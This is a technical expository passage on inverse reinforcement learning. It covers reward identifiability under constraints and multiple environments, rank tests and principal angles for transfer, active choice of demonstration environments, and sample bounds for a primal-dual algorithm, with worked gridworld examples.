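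For the first choice they give an exact and efficient algorithm. It starts at the final step and works backwards, finding the longest stretch that a single reward can explain. It then starts a new stretch and repeats the search. This greedy method gives the fewest possible changes because whether one reward can explain a stretch does not depend on what comes afterwards. Any difference in later values can be offset by adding the same shaping change at every step of the stretch. (The printed proof adjusts only the last step, which would itself be a change of reward, but adjusting every step repairs it.)

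Finding the fewest features is harder. The number needed is the rank of the matrix whose columns are the rewards at each step, and rank is difficult to minimise in general. Shehab and colleagues instead minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard convex substitute. They do not prove that this finds the fewest features in their problem.

They tested both methods in a grid with 25 cells, five actions and 50 steps. In the first test, the reward changed five times. The algorithm found all five changes when given either the expert's exact policy or 8 million recorded runs. It found an average of 3.5 changes with 1 million runs and only 1.1 with 200,000. When data is sparse, the algorithm produces a reward that is too simple, and even in this small grid it needed more than a million runs to find every change.

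The second test concerned transfer. The true reward was a changing mixture of two features, one for a home cell and one for a water cell. The researchers inferred rewards from the exact policy in an open grid and computed new policies for two altered grids, one with barriers and the other with "sticky" cells that hold the agent in place 80% of the time. The table shows how well each policy predicted the behaviour that the true reward would produce, measured by log-likelihood. Values closer to zero are better.

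| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| From the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| From the few-features method | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Original policy, reused unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| From an earlier method with drifting weights | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| From a method with a fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The few-features method came close to the true reward in both grids. In the grid with barriers, both older methods did worse than reusing the original policy, so inferring a reward does not always help with transfer. However, the experiments covered only one kind of reward in very small environments, and the true reward did have few features.

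Neither method deals with constraints. Active costs could be added to the equations without making them harder to solve, but preferring simple rewards might not give the right multiplier. In the one-state problem with a cap of 0.75, a method that penalises large rewards would always choose the smallest candidate gap, 1.10, which amounts to assuming that the expert had no wish to exceed the cap.

### The gridworld experiment

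Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the effect of restricting the reward in the gridworld described earlier. The learner knows the expert's exact occupancy measure, and the agent may spend at most 2% of discounted time in each of two restricted areas. The agent has four actions. Each move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise takes the agent to a random neighbouring cell.

They compared two classes of state-only rewards. The larger class has one feature for each of the 36 cells. The smaller class has features only for the 20 cells on the edge of the grid, so it fixes the reward of the 16 inner cells at zero. Both classes contain the true reward. They inferred a reward from each class twice, once modelling the constraints and once ignoring them.

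The smaller class passes the rank test. It cannot produce a constant reward, since that would give the inner cells a reward too. Because the class passes, each restricted area must also include at least one inner cell; otherwise the area's cost would be a sum of edge features. The larger class fails because it contains the constants and both constraint costs, so the overlap has at least three dimensions.

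The researchers measured errors under the original budgets ("training") and with the limits removed ("test"). The occupancy error is the sum of the absolute differences between the learned policy's and the expert's shares of time. The loss is measured in true reward plus entropy.

| Constraints | Features | Training: occupancy error | Training: loss | Test: occupancy error | Test: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
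| Modelled | 20 | 9.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Modelled | 36 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.021 | 0.0017 |
| Ignored | 20 | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Ignored | 36 | 0.0093 | 0.010 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

With the constraints modelled, both classes reproduced the expert almost perfectly in training, as every candidate must. They differed when the constraints were removed. The class with 20 features had only one candidate left, so its test errors are numerical noise. The class with 36 features had many, and the one the algorithm returned had slightly wrong rewards for the restricted areas. Maps of the inferred rewards show a nearly perfect match for 20 features and a small mismatch for 36.

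When the constraints are ignored, the inferred reward has to include a penalty for the restricted areas. The class with 20 features cannot express this penalty for the inner cells, which explains its poor fit in training. The class with 36 features can, so in theory it should have matched the expert exactly. Its training loss of 0.010 probably means the algorithm had not fully converged. This class also had the largest test loss, presumably because its penalties still kept the agent out of the restricted areas after the constraints were removed.

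The experiment illustrates the theory well, but it is a favourable case. It used one grid and one expert, and the smaller reward class was restricted using the correct information that the inner cells give zero reward.

### What a wrong restriction costs

If no reward in the chosen class explains the expert, the method of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour returns the reward under which the expert is least suboptimal. For weighted sums of features, this means matching the expert's average feature values. If the observer ignores the budget in the switching-budget example, the state-only reward that reproduces the expert's time in state 1 works out to about 1.45 per step, although the true value is 1.

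The observer could have noticed this mistake, because the expert's odds of heading for state 1 differ between the two states, which no state-only reward allows. Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares solution when their equations have no exact one. Here it gives a value difference of about 1.27 between the states, and therefore a state-only reward of about 1.27. This is closer to the true reward but still wrong, and the observer cannot tell from the poor fit alone whether the cause is a missing constraint or a reward that depends on actions.

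Wrongly assuming that the reward stays fixed over time can be just as harmful. In the transfer test by Shehab and colleagues, the true reward changed over time. The method that assumed a fixed reward was given the true features, but its policies still did worse than the reused original policy in both new grids.

The most serious mistakes cannot be detected from the data. Suppose the expert in the two-state environment has the button reward, but the observer assumes a state-only reward. The location reward then fits the data perfectly. The feature also passes the rank test, because the test does not check whether the true reward belongs to the class. When the buttons swap effects, an agent with the inferred reward goes to the wrong state, and the loss is as large as for the opposite mistake described earlier.

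A larger class would include the button reward, but it would also bring back the ambiguity the restriction was meant to remove. To tell the two rewards apart, the observer would have to see what the expert does after the buttons swap effects.

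## Narrowing the candidates by observing the expert in several environments

Suppose an observer records an expert with the location reward twice, before and after the two buttons swap effects. Both times, the expert heads for state 1 with log odds of 0.9. The first record shows only that the reward is the location reward plus a constant plus k times the shaping change for the potential η = (0, 1), for some number k. After the swap, such a reward would give log odds of 0.9 + 1.8k, so the second record leaves only k = 0. The button reward, for example, has k = −1 and would give log odds of −0.9.

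In general, if r is the true reward and U₀ and U₁ are the shaping subspaces for dynamics P₀ and P₁, an unconstrained expert has the candidate set r + U₀ under P₀ and r + U₁ under P₁. As with records under several budgets, the observer keeps only the rewards in both sets, r + (U₀ ∩ U₁), which are the true reward plus any shaping change that the two environments have in common. Both subspaces always contain the constants. If they share nothing else, the observer has identified the reward up to a constant, without restricting its form.

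The argument assumes a steep regulariser, such as entropy, and an observer who knows the exact action probabilities in both environments. It also assumes that the expert pursues the same reward in both, although the observer can use two different experts if they share a reward.

### Checking whether two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two sufficiently different environments identify the reward of an entropy-regularised expert. Each policy determines the reward once its value function is known, so the observer can set the two expressions for the reward equal:

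β log(π₀(a | s) / π₁(a | s)) = (V₁(s) − γ E₁[V₁(s′)]) − (V₀(s) − γ E₀[V₀(s′)])

The left-hand side is known, so with n states and m actions this gives nm linear equations in 2n unknowns, which are the values of the two value functions at each state. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing if a shaping change in one can equal a shaping change in the other only when at least one of the potentials is constant. For such a pair, at most one reward, up to a constant, explains both policies. If none does, the observer can conclude that the experts have different rewards or that the model of them is wrong.

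This definition is awkward to check directly. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces it with an equivalent calculation and shows that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. The observer puts the columns that span the two shaping subspaces side by side and computes the rank:

rank[E − γP₀, E − γP₁] = 2|S| − 1

Here |S| is the number of states, so the matrix has 2|S| columns. Its rank is always at least one less than this, because the columns of each half can be combined to give the constants. If the rank is lower still, the environments share another shaping change.

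For the two-state environment and its swapped version, the matrix is:

| State | Button | Original, state 0 | Original, state 1 | Swapped, state 0 | Swapped, state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stay | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 0 | switch | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | stay | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | switch | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The first two columns add up to 0.1 in every row, and so do the last two. The columns have no other linear dependence, so the rank is 3, as required.

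The environments can also differ in the discount factor alone. The experts then weigh the future differently, which lets an observer separate immediate rewards from preferences over future states. In the two-state environment, an expert with the location reward moves to state 1 with log odds equal to γ, so lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the probability from 0.71 to 0.62. An expert with the button reward would stay at 0.71, because its reward comes from the press itself. Varying the discount factor works under the same condition on the dynamics that lets an observer identify a state-only reward from a single expert.

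In practice, most pairs of environments seem to pass. In the same paper, all 100 randomly drawn pairs with 18 states and five actions had the required rank of 35. Two versions of a 100-cell grid also passed, although they differed only in whether 20% or 40% of moves went to a random neighbouring cell. If no pair passes, a third environment may still help, because only shaping changes that belong to all three subspaces then remain possible.

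### Transfer when some ambiguity remains

Observing the expert in more environments does not resolve the ambiguity about parts of the state that the agent cannot control, such as the weather. The agent's actions do not affect how much reward it collects from a term that depends only on the weather, so adding such a term is a shaping change in every environment.

The observer does not always need to resolve this ambiguity. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a second rank condition, for transfer from two observed environments to a particular third one. It requires every shaping change common to the first two environments to be a shaping change in the third as well. Observing an expert in the third environment would then add no new information, so the observer can predict that expert's behaviour without seeing it. If the condition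 fails, some reward is consistent with both observed experts but gives a suboptimal policy in the third environment.

One test of this condition used a grid with 400 states, in which the wind direction is part of the state and changes at random. Records under four wind distributions were enough to predict optimal behaviour under any other, and further records added nothing. The paper's conjecture is that the number four is linked to the number of wind directions.

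Another test used a standard economic model of a firm that invests in capital while its productivity fluctuates. For two environments with volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04, the matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. The transfer condition nevertheless held for a volatility of 0.6. When the researchers also restricted the reward to a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, they could identify it exactly. The two ways of narrowing the candidates can therefore be combined. Without the restriction, neither the second environment nor anything else about the dynamics would have been enough here.

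### What active constraints add

If a budget is active, the candidate set also contains non-negative multiples of its cost, so comparing environments can rule out fewer rewards. The results below follow from the description of the candidate set for constrained experts, and the examples are calculations.

If a budget is active in both environments, adding any positive multiple of its cost to the true reward gives another reward that explains both records. The same holds for any other environment in which the budget is active, so adding more such environments never removes the ambiguity. To remove it, the observer needs at least one record in which the expert stays below the budget's limit.

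The observer can also get that record without loosening the budget, by watching the expert under dynamics that give it little reason to use up the budget, such as in a building where the restricted area is far from all of the robot's goals. For safety applications, this is an advantage over loosening the budget.

A budget that is active in only one of the two environments can still cause trouble. Suppose the observer first sees the expert with the original buttons and a limit of half the discounted time in state 1, starting from state 0. As before, every reward that gives x ≥ 0.25 per step in state 1 fits, plus a constant and k times the shaping change. Then the buttons swap effects and the limit is gone. The second record requires

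0.9x + 1.8k = 0.9

which the true values x = 1 and k = 0 satisfy, but so do x = 3 and k = −1. With the original buttons and no limit, this second reward would make the agent head for state 1 with probability 0.94 instead of 0.71. The two records leave a half-line of candidates, even though the pair of environments passes the rank test.

The ambiguity disappears if the buttons instead swap effects only in state 1, so that "stay" always leads to state 0 and "switch" always leads to state 1. The expert, again without a limit, then chooses state 1 with log odds of 0.9 from either state. A candidate with k above zero would predict lower odds from state 0 than from state 1, and one with k below zero would predict higher odds. So k must be zero, and then only x = 1 gives the right odds.

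The observer can check for this in advance by adding the active costs to the matrix. If no cost is active in both environments, it is sufficient that

rank[E − γP₀, E − γP₁, active costs] = 2|S| − 1 + number of active costs

With the limit on state 1, the full swap gives a rank of 3 and the partial swap gives the required 4. The matrix has only as many rows as there are state-action pairs, so with two actions per state the test can work with at most one active cost.

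### Passing the rank test is not enough

The rank test assumes that the observer knows each policy exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, the observer can find only a reward that makes the experts approximately optimal, and this reward may be far from the true one even if the environments pass. Cao and colleagues had already warned that the solution is stable only if the system of equations is well conditioned, meaning that its largest singular value is not too many times larger than its second-smallest. (The smallest is always zero because of the constants.)

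Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show how badly this can go with a simple example. It has two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The starting state is random, and the true reward is 1 for each step in state 1. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that action 0 in state 0 raises it by a small amount δ.

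Suppose the observer infers the opposite of the true reward, −1 for each step in state 1. In the first environment the actions have no effect, so the expert chooses at random under either reward. In the second, they have almost no effect. With δ = 0.01, the expert plays action 0 in state 0 with probability 0.498, compared with 0.502 under the reversed reward. The observer would need about 50,000 recorded choices in that state to reduce the standard error to half this difference, even though the pair of environments passes the rank test for every δ above zero.

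In a third environment, state 1 is a trap, and an agent in state 0 stays there only if it picks action 0. (The paper prints a slightly different rule, but its figures fit this one.) An agent with the true reward leaves state 0 with probability 0.79 at each step. An agent with the reversed reward leaves with probability 0.04, so it avoids what the expert wanted, even though that reward came from two nearly perfect fits. Using the reversed reward loses about 4.81 in total discounted reward and entropy, or 0.48 after scaling by 1 − γ.

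The same problem affects estimates of the dynamics, because a tiny error in a transition probability can change the rank of a matrix. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore gives a version of the test with a margin. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, the true matrices pass whenever the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor, where |A| is the number of actions. This rules out false passes, but the true matrices may still pass only narrowly, as in the example with δ.

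### Measuring how different two environments are

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the pass/fail test with the principal angles between the two shaping subspaces. Two subspaces of dimension n have n principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, but using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. A singular value decomposition gives all the angles at once.

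The first principal angle between two shaping subspaces is always zero, because both contain the constants. The second angle, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the environments pass the rank test. For the original and swapped buttons, it is the angle between the two shaping changes for η = (0, 1) after subtracting their averages:

(−0.05, −0.95, 0.05, 0.95) and (−0.95, −0.05, 0.95, 0.05)

The cosine is 0.19 / 1.81 ≈ 0.105, so θ₂ is about 84 degrees. In the example with the reversed reward, θ₂ is only about 0.4 degrees at δ = 0.01.

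Similar dynamics always have small principal angles, but very different dynamics can have them too. For example, if every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75 in one environment and 0.25 in another, the dynamics differ greatly, but both environments have the same shaping subspace because the actions have no effect in either. An observer who chooses environments by how much their dynamics differ could therefore pick a pair whose second environment doesn't help narrow the candidates.

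The angles matter because behaviour depends on the reward only up to shaping. The relevant distance between two rewards in a given environment is the length of their difference after subtracting the nearest shaping change. For the true and reversed rewards, the distances are:

| What the observer may subtract | Remaining distance |
|---|---|
| Shaping changes in the first environment | 0 |
| Shaping changes in the second environment (δ = 0.01) | 0.013 |
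| Shaping changes in the third environment | 1.51 |
| Constants only | 2 |

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if this distance between two rewards is d in some environment, the policy that is optimal for one loses between σd²/2 and d²/(2κ) under the other. The constant κ measures how strongly the regulariser curves, and σ depends on the regulariser, the environment and the size of the allowed rewards.

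### Transfer anywhere from two environments

The main theorem uses both halves of this inequality. Suppose the observer has found a reward under which each of the two experts loses at most ε̂ in its own environment. Then the reward is ε-transferable to every possible set of dynamics, with

ε = ε̂ / (κσ sin²(θ₂ / 2))

The lower limit on the loss implies that a reward which nearly explains an expert must be near the true reward, up to shaping in that expert's environment. With two experts, the error in the reward therefore lies within √(2ε̂/σ) of the shaping subspaces of both environments. These subspaces are like two lines that cross at an angle θ₂. Strips of half-width √(2ε̂/σ) around the lines overlap in a diamond whose farthest corner is √(2ε̂/σ) / sin(θ₂/2) from the centre. This distance bounds the error up to a constant, and therefore up to shaping in any new environment. The upper limit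 on the loss then converts it into a bound on the loss.

At 84 degrees, 1/sin²(θ₂/2) is about 2.2. At 0.4 degrees it is about 98,000, which makes the diamond long and thin enough to contain the reversed reward.

The theorem requires a steep regulariser with enough curvature, bounded rewards, and that every policy spend at least a share ν of its discounted time in each state. The last condition holds if the starting distribution covers all states. With more than two experts, the observer can use the pair with the largest θ₂, although the resulting bound may be loose.

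The other constants are less encouraging. With entropy regularisation, the full bound is

ε = ε̂ × 2H²D|S||A|^(2+H) exp(2RH/β) / (ν²β sin²(θ₂/2))

where H = 1/(1 − γ), R is the largest reward the observer allows, and D is the largest distance between two allowed rewards. For the two buttons with a random starting state, β = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor in front of ε̂ comes to about 3 × 10¹⁸. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the observer would need a reward that explains the experts to within about 3 × 10⁻²⁰.

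Most of this comes from the exponential term. An expert reveals little about actions it almost never takes, and the bound has to cover every reward in the class. With these settings, it allows for an expert who takes some action with probability 10⁻¹², while the expert with the location reward takes every action with probability at least 0.29. A smaller β makes the expert less random and the bound worse, because it increases the exponent. Using the Tsallis entropy with parameter 1/2 as the regulariser avoids the exponential dependence, but the factor is still about 4 × 10¹² here.

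Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that these are sufficient conditions for the worst case, and leave open how far the constants can be improved. The theorem is useful mainly because it identifies θ₂ as the quantity to maximise. It does not give the number of demonstrations needed in a real application.

### Transfer nearby from one environment

With a single expert and an unrestricted reward, the observer has to settle for approximate transfer. A second theorem bounds the loss from approximate transfer when the reward is bounded. If an expert under P₀ loses at most ε̂ under the inferred reward, the reward transfers to dynamics P with a loss of at most

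ε = (2/κ) max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²(θmax)}

where θmax is the largest principal angle between the shaping subspaces for P₀ and P.

The proof compares what remains of the reward error after removing shaping in each environment. The two remainders differ by at most sin(θmax) times the size of the error, which is at most D. More demonstrations reduce the first term in the formula but not the second, which reflects shaping changes that are harmless under P₀ but harmful under P.

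The two theorems thus imply that an observer who sees the expert in only one environment should choose one as similar as possible to the environment where the agent will work, while an observer who sees the expert in two should choose environments as different as possible from each other. In the second case, it no longer matters where the agent will work.

### The windy gridworld

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the effect of the angle in a six-by-six grid with wind. Each move succeeds, and the wind then pushes the agent one cell further with probability equal to the wind strength. The wind blew north for one expert and east for the other, at the same strength. They tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and found that θ₂ grows with wind strength.

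For each strength, the researchers gave the observer between 1,000 and a million 100-step demonstrations per expert. They used ten true rewards, each with values of 1 or −1 on ten randomly chosen state-action pairs. An algorithm that fits both experts at once then inferred one reward value for every state-action pair. The researchers tested the inferred rewards in two new environments. One had full-strength wind towards the south. The other had no wind, but its four actions were rotated so that, for example, "right" moved the agent down.

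Stronger wind brought the inferred reward closer to the true one, up to a constant, and reduced the loss in both new environments. The loss fell more in the grid with rotated actions. More demonstrations also brought the inferred reward closer to the true one. When the angle was small, the result depended heavily on the algorithm's random initial reward. This would be expected if the data barely constrain the reward in some directions, so that its initial values there hardly change.

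The results agree with the theorem's prediction about the angle and show that transfer can work long before the theoretical constants guarantee it. But they don't isolate the angle's effect, since changing the wind strength also changes the experts' policies and how often they visit each cell. The experiment also used a very large number of demonstrations for a grid with 36 cells.

### Choosing where to observe the expert

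So far the observer has taken the environments as given, but environments are often easy to change, while demonstrations are hard to get. A robotics lab, for example, can easily vary an object's weight or friction, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Villin and colleagues study an observer who has a fixed list of possible dynamics and decides each round where to ask for the next demonstrations, aiming to minimise the largest loss over the list.

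Their method measures how much a demonstration under given dynamics would reveal. They consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features and tasks with a fixed number of steps. For each P on the list, they compute how sharply the expert's optimal value curves as the feature weights change. Where the curvature is large, small changes in the reward lead to visible changes in behaviour, so a few demonstrations are enough to estimate it. In the direction of a shaping change the curvature is zero. Write I(P) for the matrix of these curvatures and I(k) for the sum of the matrices from the first k rounds. The information gain of P is then the largest value of

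(v · I(P)v) / (v · I(k)v)

over all directions v that the earlier rounds have covered. It is large if P would reveal something about a direction that is still poorly known.

The information gain of the dynamics P also limits how badly the current estimate can transfer to P. Once the estimate is close enough to the truth, the loss under P is at most this gain times a factor that doesn't depend on P. The gain is large when behaviour under P is sensitive to a part of the reward that the observer hardly knows. The environment with the worst guarantee is therefore also the one where a demonstration would help most.

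This leads to an algorithm with two phases:

1. The observer cycles through all the dynamics on the list until the reward estimate is reliable.
2. In each later round, the observer computes the information gains from the current estimate, requests demonstrations where the gain is largest, and estimates the reward again.

The first phase is necessary for the proof because the curvature depends on the unknown true reward. An observer with a poor estimate of that reward could misjudge which dynamics are informative.

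After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the largest loss over the list is, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms, at most

d⋆ d_U / (nm)

Here d_U is the number of independent reward directions that at least one environment on the list can reveal, and d⋆ is the same number adjusted for noise in the demonstrations. Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound. The result holds if the first phase takes up at most half of the rounds and m is not too large. The length of the list affects only the first phase. If the observer keeps cycling through the list, the same analysis gives a bound with the length of the list in place of d_U. Choosing actively therefore helps when the list is long and many of its entries are redundant.

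For dynamics not on the list, the bound has a second term that shrinks only with a better list of environments, not with more demonstrations. It measures how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on reward directions that no environment on the list reveals, and it is the counterpart of the D² sin²(θmax) term for a single expert.

### How much active choice saves

Villin and colleagues first tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. They built lists of ten dynamics and controlled the principal angles between them. When all ten had the same shaping subspace, it made no difference which ones the algorithm chose, and imitating the expert worked about as well as inferring a reward. When all pairs were about equally different, the algorithm chose each of the ten about equally often. It helped most when some pairs differed more than others. In that case,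 it mostly chose dynamics that were similar to many others and the one that was least like the rest.

The next table shows the largest loss over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Evenly different list | Uneven list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycling first, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
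| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

On both lists, inferring a reward did worse than copying the policy when the observer had seen the expert in only one environment. IRL did better in new environments only after the observer had seen the expert under several dynamics. On the evenly different list, seeing several dynamics mattered far more than choosing them cleverly.

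The second test used 100 mazes with 49 cells and three goals of unknown value. Active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100. The version with a first phase caught up after about 60. The algorithm often chose mazes that were impossible to solve. If the expert cannot reach any goal and wanders at random through an open maze, the observer learns that all the cells the expert can reach have the same reward. The observer learns little about those cells from an ordinary demonstration, in which the expert walks straight to a goal.

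In both tests, the method did at least as well without the first phase as with it, although the guarantee holds only when the phase is included. Villin and colleagues conclude that their theory is too cautious about this phase. They could not compute how long the theory requires the phase to be, because the answer depends on the true reward, so they used a third of the demonstrations for it. All the environments were small enough for exact calculation. It is unclear how much of the saving would remain in a realistic robotics task, where the observer would have to approximate the policies and curvatures.

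Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) introduced the environment-design method in the table, which looks for the environment in which the current reward estimate is likely to perform worst. In their experiments, this gave more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than random environments did, but they proved no guarantee. It is also slower, because the number of reinforcement learning problems it must solve in each round grows with both the length of the list and the number of earlier rounds. The newer method reuses policies it has already computed to estimate the reward.

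### Constrained experts

The guarantees of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) and of Villin and colleagues concern experts without constraints. An active budget breaks a step in both proofs, because experts whose rewards differ by more than shaping can then behave identically. A perfect fit therefore no longer implies that the inferred reward is close to the true one. That implication was the first step in the argument with the two strips.

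A cap also makes the curvature change abruptly. In the one-state problem with β = 1 and no cap, the expert's optimal value has a curvature of p(1 − p) in the reward gap, where p is the probability of action 2. With a cap of 0.75 on action 2, the curvature follows this formula up to a gap of 1.10, where it is 0.19, and then drops to zero. The proof for active choice requires the curvature to change gradually, so it does not cover this case. The selection rule might still work, since it would score an environment in which the budget is active as uninformative about that cost and select one where the expert stays below the limit. But if the current estimate put the gap on the wrong side of 1.10, the rule would misidentify those environments.

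## Estimating the reward from a limited number of demonstrations

Most of the results so far assume that the observer knows the expert's occupancy measure exactly. A real observer has only a limited number of recorded runs, each of finite length. In 2023, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turned their theory into a procedure for this case. They also proved how many runs are enough to find a reward whose optimal policy does nearly as well as the expert in the same environment.

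### The min-max problem

To test a reward r, the observer can ask how much better than the expert a feasible policy could do under it. If no policy could do better, r is a candidate. The procedure looks for the reward that makes this advantage as small as possible:

min over allowed rewards r, max over feasible μ, of r·(μ − μᴱ) − f(μ)

Adding the constant f(μᴱ) makes the inner maximum equal to the expert's loss under r. This loss cannot be negative, because μᴱ is feasible, and it is zero exactly when the expert is optimal for r. So if any allowed reward explains the expert, the solutions are exactly the candidate set. Because f(μᴱ) doesn't affect which rewards are solutions, the observer only has to estimate how the expert divides its time, not the expert's entropy.

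The usual estimate of the occupancy measure goes back to Abbeel and Ng. With N runs that stop after step T, it is

μ̂(s, a) = (1 − γ)/N × the sum of γᵗ over all runs and steps t ≤ T at which the expert plays a in s

With γ = 0.9 and T = 42, these shares add up to 0.989, because the remaining weight belongs to steps after the cut-off. This small gap matters if the rewards have no size limit. A constant reward of −c changes the objective by −0.011c, so the observer could lower the objective without limit by increasing c, and the problem would have no solution. Sampling noise causes similar trouble, since μ̂ rarely satisfies the flow equations exactly. The observer therefore has to limit the size of the reward.

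Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use weighted sums of features, r = Φw, with a bound on the weights. Swapping the minimum and the maximum then gives an equivalent problem, which is to find the feasible μ that minimises f(μ) plus a measure of how far its average feature values are from the expert's. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1 (a 1-norm bound), this measure is the largest mismatch in any single feature, because the worst choice of weights puts all the weight on that feature. If the squared weights add up to at most 1 (a 2-norm bound), it is the Euclidean length of the vector of mismatches.

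### The primal-dual algorithm

The algorithm improves the policy, the reward and the multipliers together. It starts with all weights w and multipliers ξ at zero and repeats four steps, with step size η:

1. Compute the current reward minus the current penalties, Φw − Ψξ.
2. Improve the policy for this combined reward with one natural policy gradient step. Each new action probability is proportional to π(a | s)^(1−λ) exp(λQ(s, a)/β), where λ = ηβ/(1 − γ).
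3. Subtract η times the feature mismatch, Φ·(μ − μ̂), from w, where μ is the new policy's occupancy measure. If w now exceeds its bound, move it to the nearest allowed point.
4. Subtract η times the unused budget, b − Ψ·μ, from ξ, and replace any negative multiplier with zero.

A natural policy gradient step measures the size of a change by its effect on the action probabilities. At λ = 1, the step discards the old action probabilities and applies the softmax formula to the old policy's Q-values, a standard method called soft policy iteration. A smaller λ moves the policy only part of the way toward that result. The third step lowers a feature's weight if the learner encounters the feature more than the expert did and raises it if the learner encounters it less. The fourth step raises a multiplier when the learner is over budget.

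The procedure can reproduce the expert's behaviour without recovering the true reward, as the one-state problem with a cap of 0.75 on action 2 shows. Suppose the observer knows the expert's share of 0.75 exactly, the only feature is action 2, and λ and the step size for w and ξ are both 1. By calculation, starting from a weight of zero, the learner's first share is 0.5, so the weight rises to 0.25, then to 0.44, and settles at 1.10 with a multiplier of zero. Starting from a weight of 3, the learner at first exceeds the cap, so the weight falls and the multiplier rises until they reach 2.05 and 0.95. Both runs reproduce the expert perfectly because behaviour depends only on the difference between weight and multiplier, but their separate values depend on the starting point. The true reward gap is 2, so the usual start at zero gives the worse estimate here.

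Existing proofs show that this algorithm converges for constrained problems with a known reward and for unconstrained IRL, but they do not cover constrained IRL. The researchers also wrote a version that works directly with occupancy measures. This makes the problem convex in the reward and concave in μ, so convergence guarantees exist and any convex regulariser can be used. But they used the policy version in their experiments because it was easier to tune and converged faster.

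### How many demonstrations are enough

The guarantee applies to rewards with d features whose absolute weights add up to at most 1. Let R be the largest absolute value of any feature. To keep the loss below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is sufficient to have

N = ⌈(32R²/ε²) ln(2d/δ)⌉ runs with T = ⌈ln(ε/(8R)) / ln γ⌉

The loss is for the policy that is optimal under the inferred reward. It is measured by the true reward plus the entropy term, in the expert's own environment and under the same budgets. For R = 1, 36 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 23,272 runs. With γ = 0.9, each run is 42 decisions long, so the observer needs about a million recorded decisions.

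The proof bounds two errors in the average feature values. The first, from cutting the runs short, is at most ε/8. The second, from sampling, is below ε/4 for all d features by Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers can stray from its mean. The error in the objective is then less than ε/2 for every reward and policy at once. Comparing the learned policy with the expert uses this bound twice, which gives a total bound of ε.

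The required number of runs grows only logarithmically with the number of features. One feature for each of the 144 state-action pairs would require 27,708 runs. Greater accuracy increases the number much faster, since halving ε quadruples it. The formula is also conservative. For features that are always 0 or 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires only a quarter as many runs, because the averages vary over half the range that the proof assumes.

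A small loss does not guarantee a close match in behaviour. With entropy regularisation, the total absolute difference between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities in a state is at most √(2ε/β) on average over the states the expert visits. For ε = 0.1 and β = 1, this bound is 0.45, out of a maximum possible difference of 2. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would require an ε of 0.005 and about 9.3 million runs.

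The theorem does not cover transfer, and with an active budget the inferred reward can be very unreliable even if the loss is tiny. Suppose an observer records 200 independent choices by the capped expert, so the standard error of the share of action 2 is 0.03. If the recorded share is 0.72, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.72/0.28) ≈ 0.94. If it is 0.78, no feasible policy can play action 2 that often, and the objective keeps falling as the gap grows, so the procedure returns the largest gap the class allows. If that maximum is 5, two samples that differ only by chance give gaps of 0.94 and 5. Both rewards work well under the cap, with losses of 0.03 and zero, but without it they predict shares of 0.72 and 0.99, while the expert's would be 0.88.

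### Finite data in the gridworld

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the procedure in the 36-cell gridworld described earlier, with one feature per cell. They gave the learner 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 expert runs of 10,000 steps each, and repeated every setting with ten independent sets of runs. They compared learners that modelled the two restricted areas with learners that ignored them. They also compared a 1-norm bound of 1 on the weights with a 2-norm bound of 1/√2.

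When the learner modelled the constraints, its policy came steadily closer to the expert's as the number of runs grew. When it ignored them, the policy error was large. According to the researchers, this is because no reward in the class reproduces the expert's policy without the constraints. The true reward is 0.5 in two cells, which uses up the 1-norm bound and leaves no room for penalties on the restricted areas.

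The choice of norm had a large effect on the inferred reward. With the 1-norm bound, it was much closer to the true reward, up to a constant, whether or not the learner modelled the constraints. The researchers attribute this to sparsity, since 34 of the 36 true weights are zero and moving weights back inside a 1-norm bound sets many small ones to exactly zero.

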